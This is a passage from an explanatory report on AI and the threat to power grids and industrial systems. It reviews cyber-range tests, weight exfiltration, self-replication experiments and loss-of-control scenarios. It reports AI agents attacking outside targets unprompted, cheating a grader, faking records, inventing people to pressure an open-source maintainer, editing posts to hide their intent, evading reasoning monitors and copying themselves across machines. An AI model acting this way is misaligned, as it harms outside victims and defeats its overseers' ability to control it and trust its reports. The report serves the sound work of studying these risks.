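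Help Net Security goes further than its own argument supports when it concludes that a model which can recognise an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies exactly the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare. The scarce knowledge in the food plant was how to destroy a compressor, whereas in Monterrey Claude identified which computer mattered. ZionSiphon's developers did not need that kind of help. They already knew they wanted to change chlorine and pressure, but they had not managed to write code that would do it.

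Dragos's finding that AI added no new industrial capability is the more credible because it does nothing to help the firm sell protection.

### AI-written tools for controllers

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and the US departments responsible for energy and water jointly warned that unnamed attackers in the United States were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers, which run industrial machinery. According to the warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change data in controllers that their owners had left exposed or poorly protected. Energy and water were among the sectors targeted most.

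The agencies judged that the attackers were probably carrying out long-term reconnaissance. They were testing their tools on particular models and reading data from controllers to understand each site before causing disruption. The warning reports no damage. It describes AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that such tools require, but gives no measurements.

This goes further than Monterrey because AI wrote code that works on the controllers themselves. By the know-how argument, though, sending commands to a controller was always the easy part, and the scripts rely on public information and software libraries. The reconnaissance matters more, because an attacker who reads a controller's data for months can learn what each value means at that site, and so get past the protection that comes from sites having different equipment.

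Other attackers are collecting similar information without any reported help from AI. The Iran-linked hackers who have been targeting American controllers since March 2026 copied project files, which hold the instructions engineers wrote for a particular plant, and falsified the readings on operators' screens. They used the manufacturer's own configuration software. In the autumn of 2025, the security firm Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read controllers' data, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries, according to Help Net Security. Attempts to change data came from only one machine.

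### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, a company that sells security assessments for industrial networks, tested whether AI models could plan a whole attack. It gave ten models information about simulated water and electricity systems and ran 16,980 tests, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Of these, 13,884 required a single decision, 2,520 required a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs.

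| Models | Workable attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 89.5–92.9% |
| Best non-American open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

These are a vendor's results, and Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. Frenos reported that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. The study did not show that a model could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. The researchers also supplied the information about each system, so the models skipped much of the reconnaissance that real attackers spend months on. The plan in Monterrey also looked sound, but it failed when Claude could not guess a password.

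The gap in the table between open-weight models and those offered only through a company's own service may matter more than the top score. A company can monitor how its service is used, refuse requests and close accounts, but no company can do so when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. If the figures are right, the models best at planning are the ones that can still be monitored. That protection will shrink if open-weight models catch up.

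### What Britain's cyber agency expects by 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* examines how AI will change the threat up to 2028. In his speech, Horne gave the agency's judgement that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI over the same period against known weaknesses in the older technology of Britain's critical infrastructure, as ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports. RUSI's account adds that they would do this at scale. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent.

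The forecast is mainly about the quantity of attacks. In its previous assessment, which covered the period to 2027, the NCSC had already judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. Its 2026 annual report found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of real accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. As an example of the scale that AI allows, the same article cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that a China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

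### Is the limit falling?

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to soon close the skill gap between today's clumsy attackers and the experts of the past. It reasons that industrial companies increasingly use public models for OT tasks, and that the models accumulate engineering knowledge from this use, which attackers will one day exploit. This mechanism is doubtful because the big providers generally do not train on business customers' data by default. But models can learn a lot of engineering from published manuals and textbooks, so the prediction could still be right.

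The attacks known so far fit a more cautious view, that AI has made the early steps easier but has helped little with the hard one. Attackers have used it to find targets, write tools and try passwords. There is no public case of an attacker learning from AI how to break a machine, and neither Kaspersky nor Help Net Security mentions AI in its account of the food plant.

Making the early steps of an attack easier can lead to more destructive attacks, even if attackers learn no new engineering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers break into 1,000 industrial companies a year, reach the controls in 5 percent of cases, and know how to do serious damage in one in 50 of the cases where they reach them. That produces one destructive attack a year. If AI makes break-ins ten times as common and doubles the share that reach the controls, the number rises to 20. If AI improves only the know-how,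 so that attackers could do serious damage in one in five of the cases where they reach the controls, the number rises to 10.

The figure of 20 is probably too high, because the people AI draws into hacking would on average know less about machinery than current hackers. The extra attacks would also fall mostly on small sites with old, exposed equipment, where damage stays local. More widespread know-how would be more dangerous for large plants and the grid, where an intruder who reaches the controls still has to get past protective devices and understand how the system will react.

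Evidence from real attacks also lags behind what AI can do. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, months before the Mexican intrusions began, and developers have released much stronger models since. Laboratory tests, such as the simulated attack on an industrial control system in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, can detect a new ability before an attacker uses it.

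## What can AI systems do against networks in controlled tests?

The most capable AI models of late 2026 can take over a simulated, well-protected company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. An earlier model also completed a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but in only three of ten attempts. Both results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release.

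### How a cyber range measures an agent

AISI runs these tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks and defences. Evaluators connect a model to a computer on or next to the network, give it a goal, and let it work until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

The agent may start outside the network and have to find a way in, or start inside it, as if an employee had already opened a malicious attachment. The goal might be to obtain a protected file, gain an administrator's powers or take control of a machine.

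Evaluators set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a failure only shows that the agent failed within that budget. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges. Results would probably still improve with more, especially for recent models, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If a test's designers have planned a route to the goal, they can divide it into steps and count how many an agent completes. The count distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. But steps differ in difficulty, so completing seven steps on one range can be harder than completing 32 on another.

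### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a test that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The AI agent starts inside the network, which has planted weaknesses and no defenders. In a paper on multi-step attack scenarios published earlier in 2026, AISI measured how models had improved on the test. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run, with a larger token budget, completed 22 steps.

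In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By May, a later saved version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. A gap of three successes could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, but no model had finished at all a few months earlier.

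Cooling Tower is more relevant to the grid because its target is an industrial control system. The attack has only seven steps, but it took longer for any model to finish it. In AISI's earlier paper, the newest models averaged fewer than one and a half steps, and no run got past three. The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI had explained in April that the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office computing parts of Cooling Tower. Its failure therefore revealed little about how well it could handle industrial equipment. An agent has to get through the office network before it can reach the controls, both on the test range and at a real utility.

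Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent. Even a modest rate would be dangerous if an attacker could keep trying. At 30 percent, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But evaluators can reset a test range after each failure, while a failed attempt at a real plant might stop a machine or set off an alarm, and operators would then look for an intruder.

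In the Cooling Tower test, a model got further than Claude did in Monterrey, where Claude never reached the water utility's controls. But Cooling Tower's designers had made sure there was a route to the controls. Completing the test also does not show that a model could work out how to wreck unfamiliar machinery, the way the attackers at the Israeli food plant did.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

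AISI also uses a larger collection of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, based on timing experts for over a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

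If the best models' horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at 8 months, which gives growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures AI performance on software tasks in a similar way.

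At 4.7 months per doubling, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow to about an hour and a half in a year. Mythos Preview far exceeded that within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. On every attempt, it solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours each. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

These scores are too high to establish the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, because estimating that length requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve 80 percent of all tasks of this length would solve all of six randomly chosen ones about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A perfect score is therefore consistent with a horizon of around eight hours or a much longer one.

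AISI keeps the token limit low partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do with more resources. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Stronger models have followed, and AISI would learn even less about them from the same tasks.

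### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, contains no power equipment.

The designers did not deliberately include a route to the goal, and they followed many recommended security practices, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. They split the network into three separately administered parts, protected the traffic between machines, reserved a separate workstation for administrators, and installed software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity. The agent had no login credentials, and its only instruction from AISI was to gain administrative control of the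 research part of the network. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. All three models AISI tested came from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
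|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The five hours in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model's typical run took three times as long and used about 73 million tokens, nearly thirty times the token limit in AISI's time-horizon tests.

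Luck probably doesn't explain these results, because a model that solved the range less than 78 percent of the time would have had under a 5 percent chance of solving it twelve times in a row.

How the models succeeded may matter more than the score. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen any of this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A model can succeed on a range with planted weaknesses by recognising a familiar flaw, but on Zero Energy it had to find ways in that the designers had not intended.

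Differences between industrial sites help protect them, but an agent that can investigate an unfamiliar network by experiment might be able to investigate an unfamiliar control system the same way. Experimenting on running machinery is much riskier for an intruder, however, because a wrong guess can stop the machine and bring an engineer to look at it.

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion, but in simulation.

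The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and was more cautious. In its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100 percent on short network-attack exercises and reliably found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's figures also show that short exercises predict little about a long attack, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent on the same network exercises but never solved Zero Energy.

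### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally block requests for help with an attack. Someone using the public version would have to get around them. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so a patient user could eventually succeed by rephrasing. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which makes a long series of attempts harder to hide.

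Software monitored individual computers on the network, but no security team, human or AI, followed up its warnings. During a 15-hour attack, an alert team would have many chances to notice something and disconnect the affected machines. Astra's ability to hide does not seem to have improved along with its other skills, since it averaged 52 percent on Irregular's exercises in evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51. But many real victims have no alert team, as the long intrusion at Littleton's utility showed. For a small utility with one person in charge of IT, a test without defenders may be realistic.

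A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach by breaking in from outside, though they still had no login credentials. The results are therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could break in. AISI plans to fix the error and test agents from both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Starting inside is still a useful test because real attackers often get that far by ordinary means.

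An agent only had to obtain one protected administrator credential to succeed, whereas real intruders usually have to find something valuable, steal or damage it, and sometimes keep their access for months. AISI also turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack, or at least different from one. AISI gave the models no internet access, which prevented them from attacking systems outside the range, as agents in some other tests have done, but also from looking anything up. The network had no employees to deceive, no forgotten old machines and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human giving directions could improve the results. It did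 not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill under these conditions, since nothing suggests they had reached their limit. But the findings don't set a minimum for what the models could do to a real company, because a good security team or a properly closed outer network might have stopped them.

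### From a simulated office to a real grid

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He also wrote that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. The simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

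This reading concerns company networks, where most of the known attacks on power systems began. The intruders who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 spent months in such networks before they opened any breakers. If an agent can do part of that work in a day for $168, an attacker could try many more companies at once, since a hundred runs would cost less than $17,000.

The tests offer much less evidence about attacks beyond the office network. Zero Energy has no controllers, relays or breakers. Cooling Tower has an industrial control system but no defenders, and its designers planned the attack route. An attacker on a real grid would still have to get past whatever separates the office from the control equipment, learn what each device does at that site, and deal with protective relays and with operators who can run equipment by hand. To cause a wide blackout, it would have to do this at many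 sites at about the same time, which none of the three ranges tests.

More realistic ranges exist. According to Computer Weekly, the SANS Institute built one with nearly 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines for an exercise with NATO's cyber defence centre, in which human teams defend a fictional energy provider against sustained attack. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes a range at the former US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that combines grid-scale hardware with simulation. Testing AI agents against human defenders on ranges like these would reveal more about the danger to a grid than testing them on another office network. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its own ranges.

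The NCSC's advice is also harder to follow in a power plant than in an office. Haigh told organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours, and to take systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. A plant that can update its turbine controller only during a yearly outage cannot fix it within hours. Taking the controller offline could mean shutting down the plant, unless engineers can disconnect the controller from other networks and keep the turbine running.

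Haigh advised treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He wrote that, according to AISI, open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by four to six months, so he expects models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to be free to download during 2027. People who run such models themselves avoid account monitoring and can retrain the models to stop refusing requests.

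## Can an AI system escape its developer and keep running on its own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. As far as published accounts show, the model behind the agents remained throughout on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could switch it off. People call this an escape, but they also use the word when an AI system copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control, which is much harder.

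| What the system does | What it needs | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its test environment | A gap in the isolation and a network connection | The developer, by ending the run |
| Copies its own weights out | Access to the weight files, a connection that can carry them, and time before anyone notices | The developer, until the transfer finishes |
| Keeps copies running elsewhere | Suitable computers, and money to rent them or stolen access | Whoever owns the computers |
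| Resists removal | Several hidden copies and a way to replace lost ones | Many owners, if they act together |

A system has fully escaped only when a copy is running somewhere else.

### Leaving a test environment

Developers run an agent's commands on isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, while the model that chooses the commands runs on other servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when agents in training began to get past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a resulting outage in July did not understand what was happening. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board the agents had set up, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

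Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents executed code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

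The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks had already found the answers by cheating. They seem to have gone to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to get the automatic grader to accept those answers as honest work. They didn't need to, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had found its answer.

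OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By then agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

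The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for the three outside investigators to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do much of the reading. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had faked, in what looked like small experiments. The total of 1,200 agents is probably about right, because a simple text search for the message board found 1,196 transcripts, but the account of what the agents were thinking is less certain.

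Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. It said Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Two days earlier AISI, the British institute behind the cyber ranges, had found unsanctioned activity in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged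 it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent broke out in that case. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long campaign, so the count makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. AISI cannot yet say when that agent understood that it was dealing with real people, though this would make no difference to a victim. AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

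AISI has since measured this tendency in a simulation with no real victims. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others install, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the task. Gooding's article for a security company, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also mentions gaps in the monitoring of the model.

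OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This finding and AISI's could both be right, because AISI's rates count completed attacks, so a more skilled model scores higher even if it tries no more often. OpenAI's evidence also has limits. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a note acknowledging that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

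Nearly all of this happened with safeguards off. When OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Customers are therefore much less likely than testers to see such behaviour. But developers test their strongest models before anyone else can use them, often with safeguards off, so an unsanctioned attack on a utility could well start inside a developer's laboratory.

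### Copying the weights out

None of these accounts confirms that a frontier model has copied out its own weights. OpenAI's account does not explicitly rule it out, and no outsider has checked, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It probably did not happen, since the agents' known projects all served to pass a test and stealing the weights would not have helped with that. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights after the incident.

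Large weight files are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second line could transfer them in 16 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one gigabyte an hour, the transfer would take five days, and the largest models would take longer still. Such a limit gives a developer time to notice the theft even after an agent has reached the files.

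The clearest evidence that a model might try to escape comes from staged experiments. Air and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they then gave the model an apparent chance to copy its weights out, it tried to in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in the comparison group. The model had no real defences to overcome, so the experiment measured its willingness under unusual conditions and provides little evidence of its ability to escape.

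A model that cannot access its own weights might instead train a successor on its output. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried this with one of the smallest pre-trained language models. The training took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the successor acquired only part of the original model's knowledge. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

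Developers have tightened their defences since July. OpenAI has restricted internet access and access to weights, and it is building stricter sandboxes. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

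That monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing. Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than its predecessor did, and OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors when testers told them to. Encryption and traffic limits work regardless of what the model writes.

Company rules on replication have meanwhile loosened. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy no longer treats the ability to replicate as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

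### Keeping copies running on other computers

Researchers began testing whether AI models could escape and keep running on their own before any model came close to doing so. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early report by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues from the team that became METR, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges.

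In April 2025 AISI's *RepliBench* broke the problem into four abilities: getting hold of the weights, obtaining money or computers, installing a copy, and keeping it running out of human reach. The best model of the time passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and the hardest versions of 9. A model passed if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a success rate of only about 7 percent per attempt was enough. Models handled the websites of cloud companies well but failed completely at the identity checks that banks and similar services require. They also struggled with realistic defences around weights and with setting up lasting copies.

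By that December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed a steep rise. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The models were good at obtaining money and computers but weaker at installing copies and keeping access. AISI judged that they would be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and had seen no model try to replicate without prompting. Both exercises tested the steps separately, but a model would have to complete all of them to replicate.

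Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined the steps in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a particular server and install a complete working copy of its model there. The rates in the table exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 19% |
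| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Those of Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they could not copy themselves. Their rates measure how often they broke into a server and set up another AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a rate of 6 percent.

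In a further run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on one rented machine. The model copied itself to a second machine, that copy did the same to a third, and the next copy to a fourth. The copying spanned three continents and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The team then stopped the experiment.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one planted, easily exploited flaw, no defences, and the specialised processors that AI models run on, and the agent knew which server to attack. Refusals also slowed the spread. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the model refused the third link of the chain 327 times in 421 runs, and only six runs produced a working copy. As with any open-weight model, retraining can remove these refusals.

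An agent could also escape without moving any weights. The program that directs an agent is small, and a copy of it on an outside computer could keep sending requests to the developer's model through a paid or stolen account. The developer could stop this by closing the account, if it could identify which one the agent was using.

### Resisting removal

The evidence is thinnest on this question. No published account describes an agent that kept running after its operator stopped it. In the Hugging Face attack, activity had already dropped sharply by 12 July because many runs, including those of the coordinating agents, had ended and had yielded nothing useful about the grader. The agents had taken over other people's servers but still depended on OpenAI to generate every token.

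The agents' projects sometimes outlasted the agents that started them. In AISI's tests, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI unknowingly wiped its agents' message board, and the agents had it back within days. An investigator who stops a run therefore has to find what it left behind. AISI's agent considered switching to a new identity after someone challenged it, as a human intruder might.

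Human intruders such as Volt Typhoon have stayed hidden for years using stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools, but a running AI model leaves a much larger trace.

### How long could a copy survive?

An escaped AI system might not survive for long because its computing use could expose it. Hintze argues that current models are so large, and so expensive to store and run, that covert spread would be easy to detect. A copy needs powerful processors around the clock, and their owner may notice the activity or the higher electricity bill. If the copy rents computers instead, it needs a steady income and a way past identity checks. Copying weights also produces an exact duplicate, which cannot improve through natural selection as a virus can. An escaped model might write itself better tools, but defenders would be buying newer models.

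Air and colleagues answer that the costs are falling. The larger of their two models in the table runs on hardware that rents for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller runs on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month, and they expect models of that size to fit on high-end consumer graphics cards. Between two successive models with the same number of parameters, successful copies rose from 0 in 25 runs to 4 in 31. Some agents also downloaded the open-weight model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine. Once a capable model is public, nobody has to secretly copy its weights out, and a person can release it on purpose with instructions to spread.

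Whether such copies multiply or die out depends on how many new ones each makes, on average, before someone removes it. That number is

t · p · d

where t is the number of suitable machines a copy finds per day, p its chance of success on each, and d the number of days before removal. Above one, the population grows. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. With that figure and a 6 percent success rate, which they measured on the third link of their chain, a copy would have to find about 1.7 suitable machines a day. At 33 percent, one every three days would do. But if owners noticed the busy processors within a day, a copy with the 6 percent rate would need nearly 17 machines a day.

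Nobody has measured t, but Air and colleagues think it is probably the main obstacle, since few servers on the internet have suitable processors and even fewer are vulnerable to attack. p would also be well below the laboratory figures on defended machines. A growing population of copies looks unlikely on present evidence, though a few copies on quietly rented computers could last much longer because they would not have to break into anything.

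For now, models small enough to hide cheaply are much worse at hacking than Astra, and a model as good as Astra would be hard to move and expensive to run. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills in 2027, but those models may still need a rack of processors, which is harder to hide than a single graphics card.

An AI system might be able to attack a power company while its weights stay in its developer's data centre. OpenAI's agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days after the test began, with their weights still in OpenAI's data centre. A system working this way would have to complete the kind of preparation that took months in Ukraine before anyone stopped the run. In July, OpenAI raised the alarm eleven days after the test began.

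## Why would an escaped AI attack a grid it needs, and how would it differ from a human attacker?

An escaped AI would run on processors that need constant electricity, so it might shut itself down by blacking out a grid. The hackers who cut power near Kyiv in 2016 did not face that risk. The AI would also depend on people to repair power lines, replace failed processors and make spare parts. No current AI system can do all that work, so a national blackout lasting months would probably stop an escaped AI in that country even if its computers had backup generators.

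An escaped AI's need for electricity is a good reason to doubt that it would deliberately wreck the grid it runs on. It is a weaker reason to expect no attack at all, because the AI could cause an outage by accident, cause one that is short or far away, or have been built by people to cause one.

### Outages by accident

The objection assumes that the AI would foresee the blackout and act to keep itself running. An agent working on a narrow task may do neither. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been looking mainly for clues about a test's automatic grader, and OpenAI quarantined the model most of them ran on as a result. An agent could likewise stop a utility's equipment while seeking money, computing power or information.

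*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The report, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to find out what writers mean by losing control of AI. The works contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which twelve were concrete enough to estimate their cost. Only two of the twelve were about infrastructure, both from a 2025 paper by Kalra and Boudreaux.

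In one scenario, American utilities give control of much of the grid to AI systems that are optimising for the wrong target. The systems impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. Consumers buy batteries, which raises demand, and the systems respond with longer blackouts and limits on battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. In the other scenario, a popular security AI treats human delay as a risk and locks administrators out, until hospitals and ports can barely operate.

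Neither AI has escaped, since people put both in charge. The stories also assume that nobody corrects the faulty goal while the damage is small, and that the AI can then defeat every human override. Defeating every override is hard to believe on today's grid, where crews can work many breakers by hand and few operators use AI even for daily forecasting. Stix and colleagues estimate that the grid scenario would cost about $2.26 trillion, but they assumed that 5 to 15 percent of demand in the United States and the EU would go unmet for three months.

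Utilities can largely avoid this danger by giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, which is the report's main advice. A program that forecasts demand, for example, does not need to be able to open a breaker. Stix and colleagues add that software can malfunction even when its goals are right, so these limits would still be needed if AI were better behaved.

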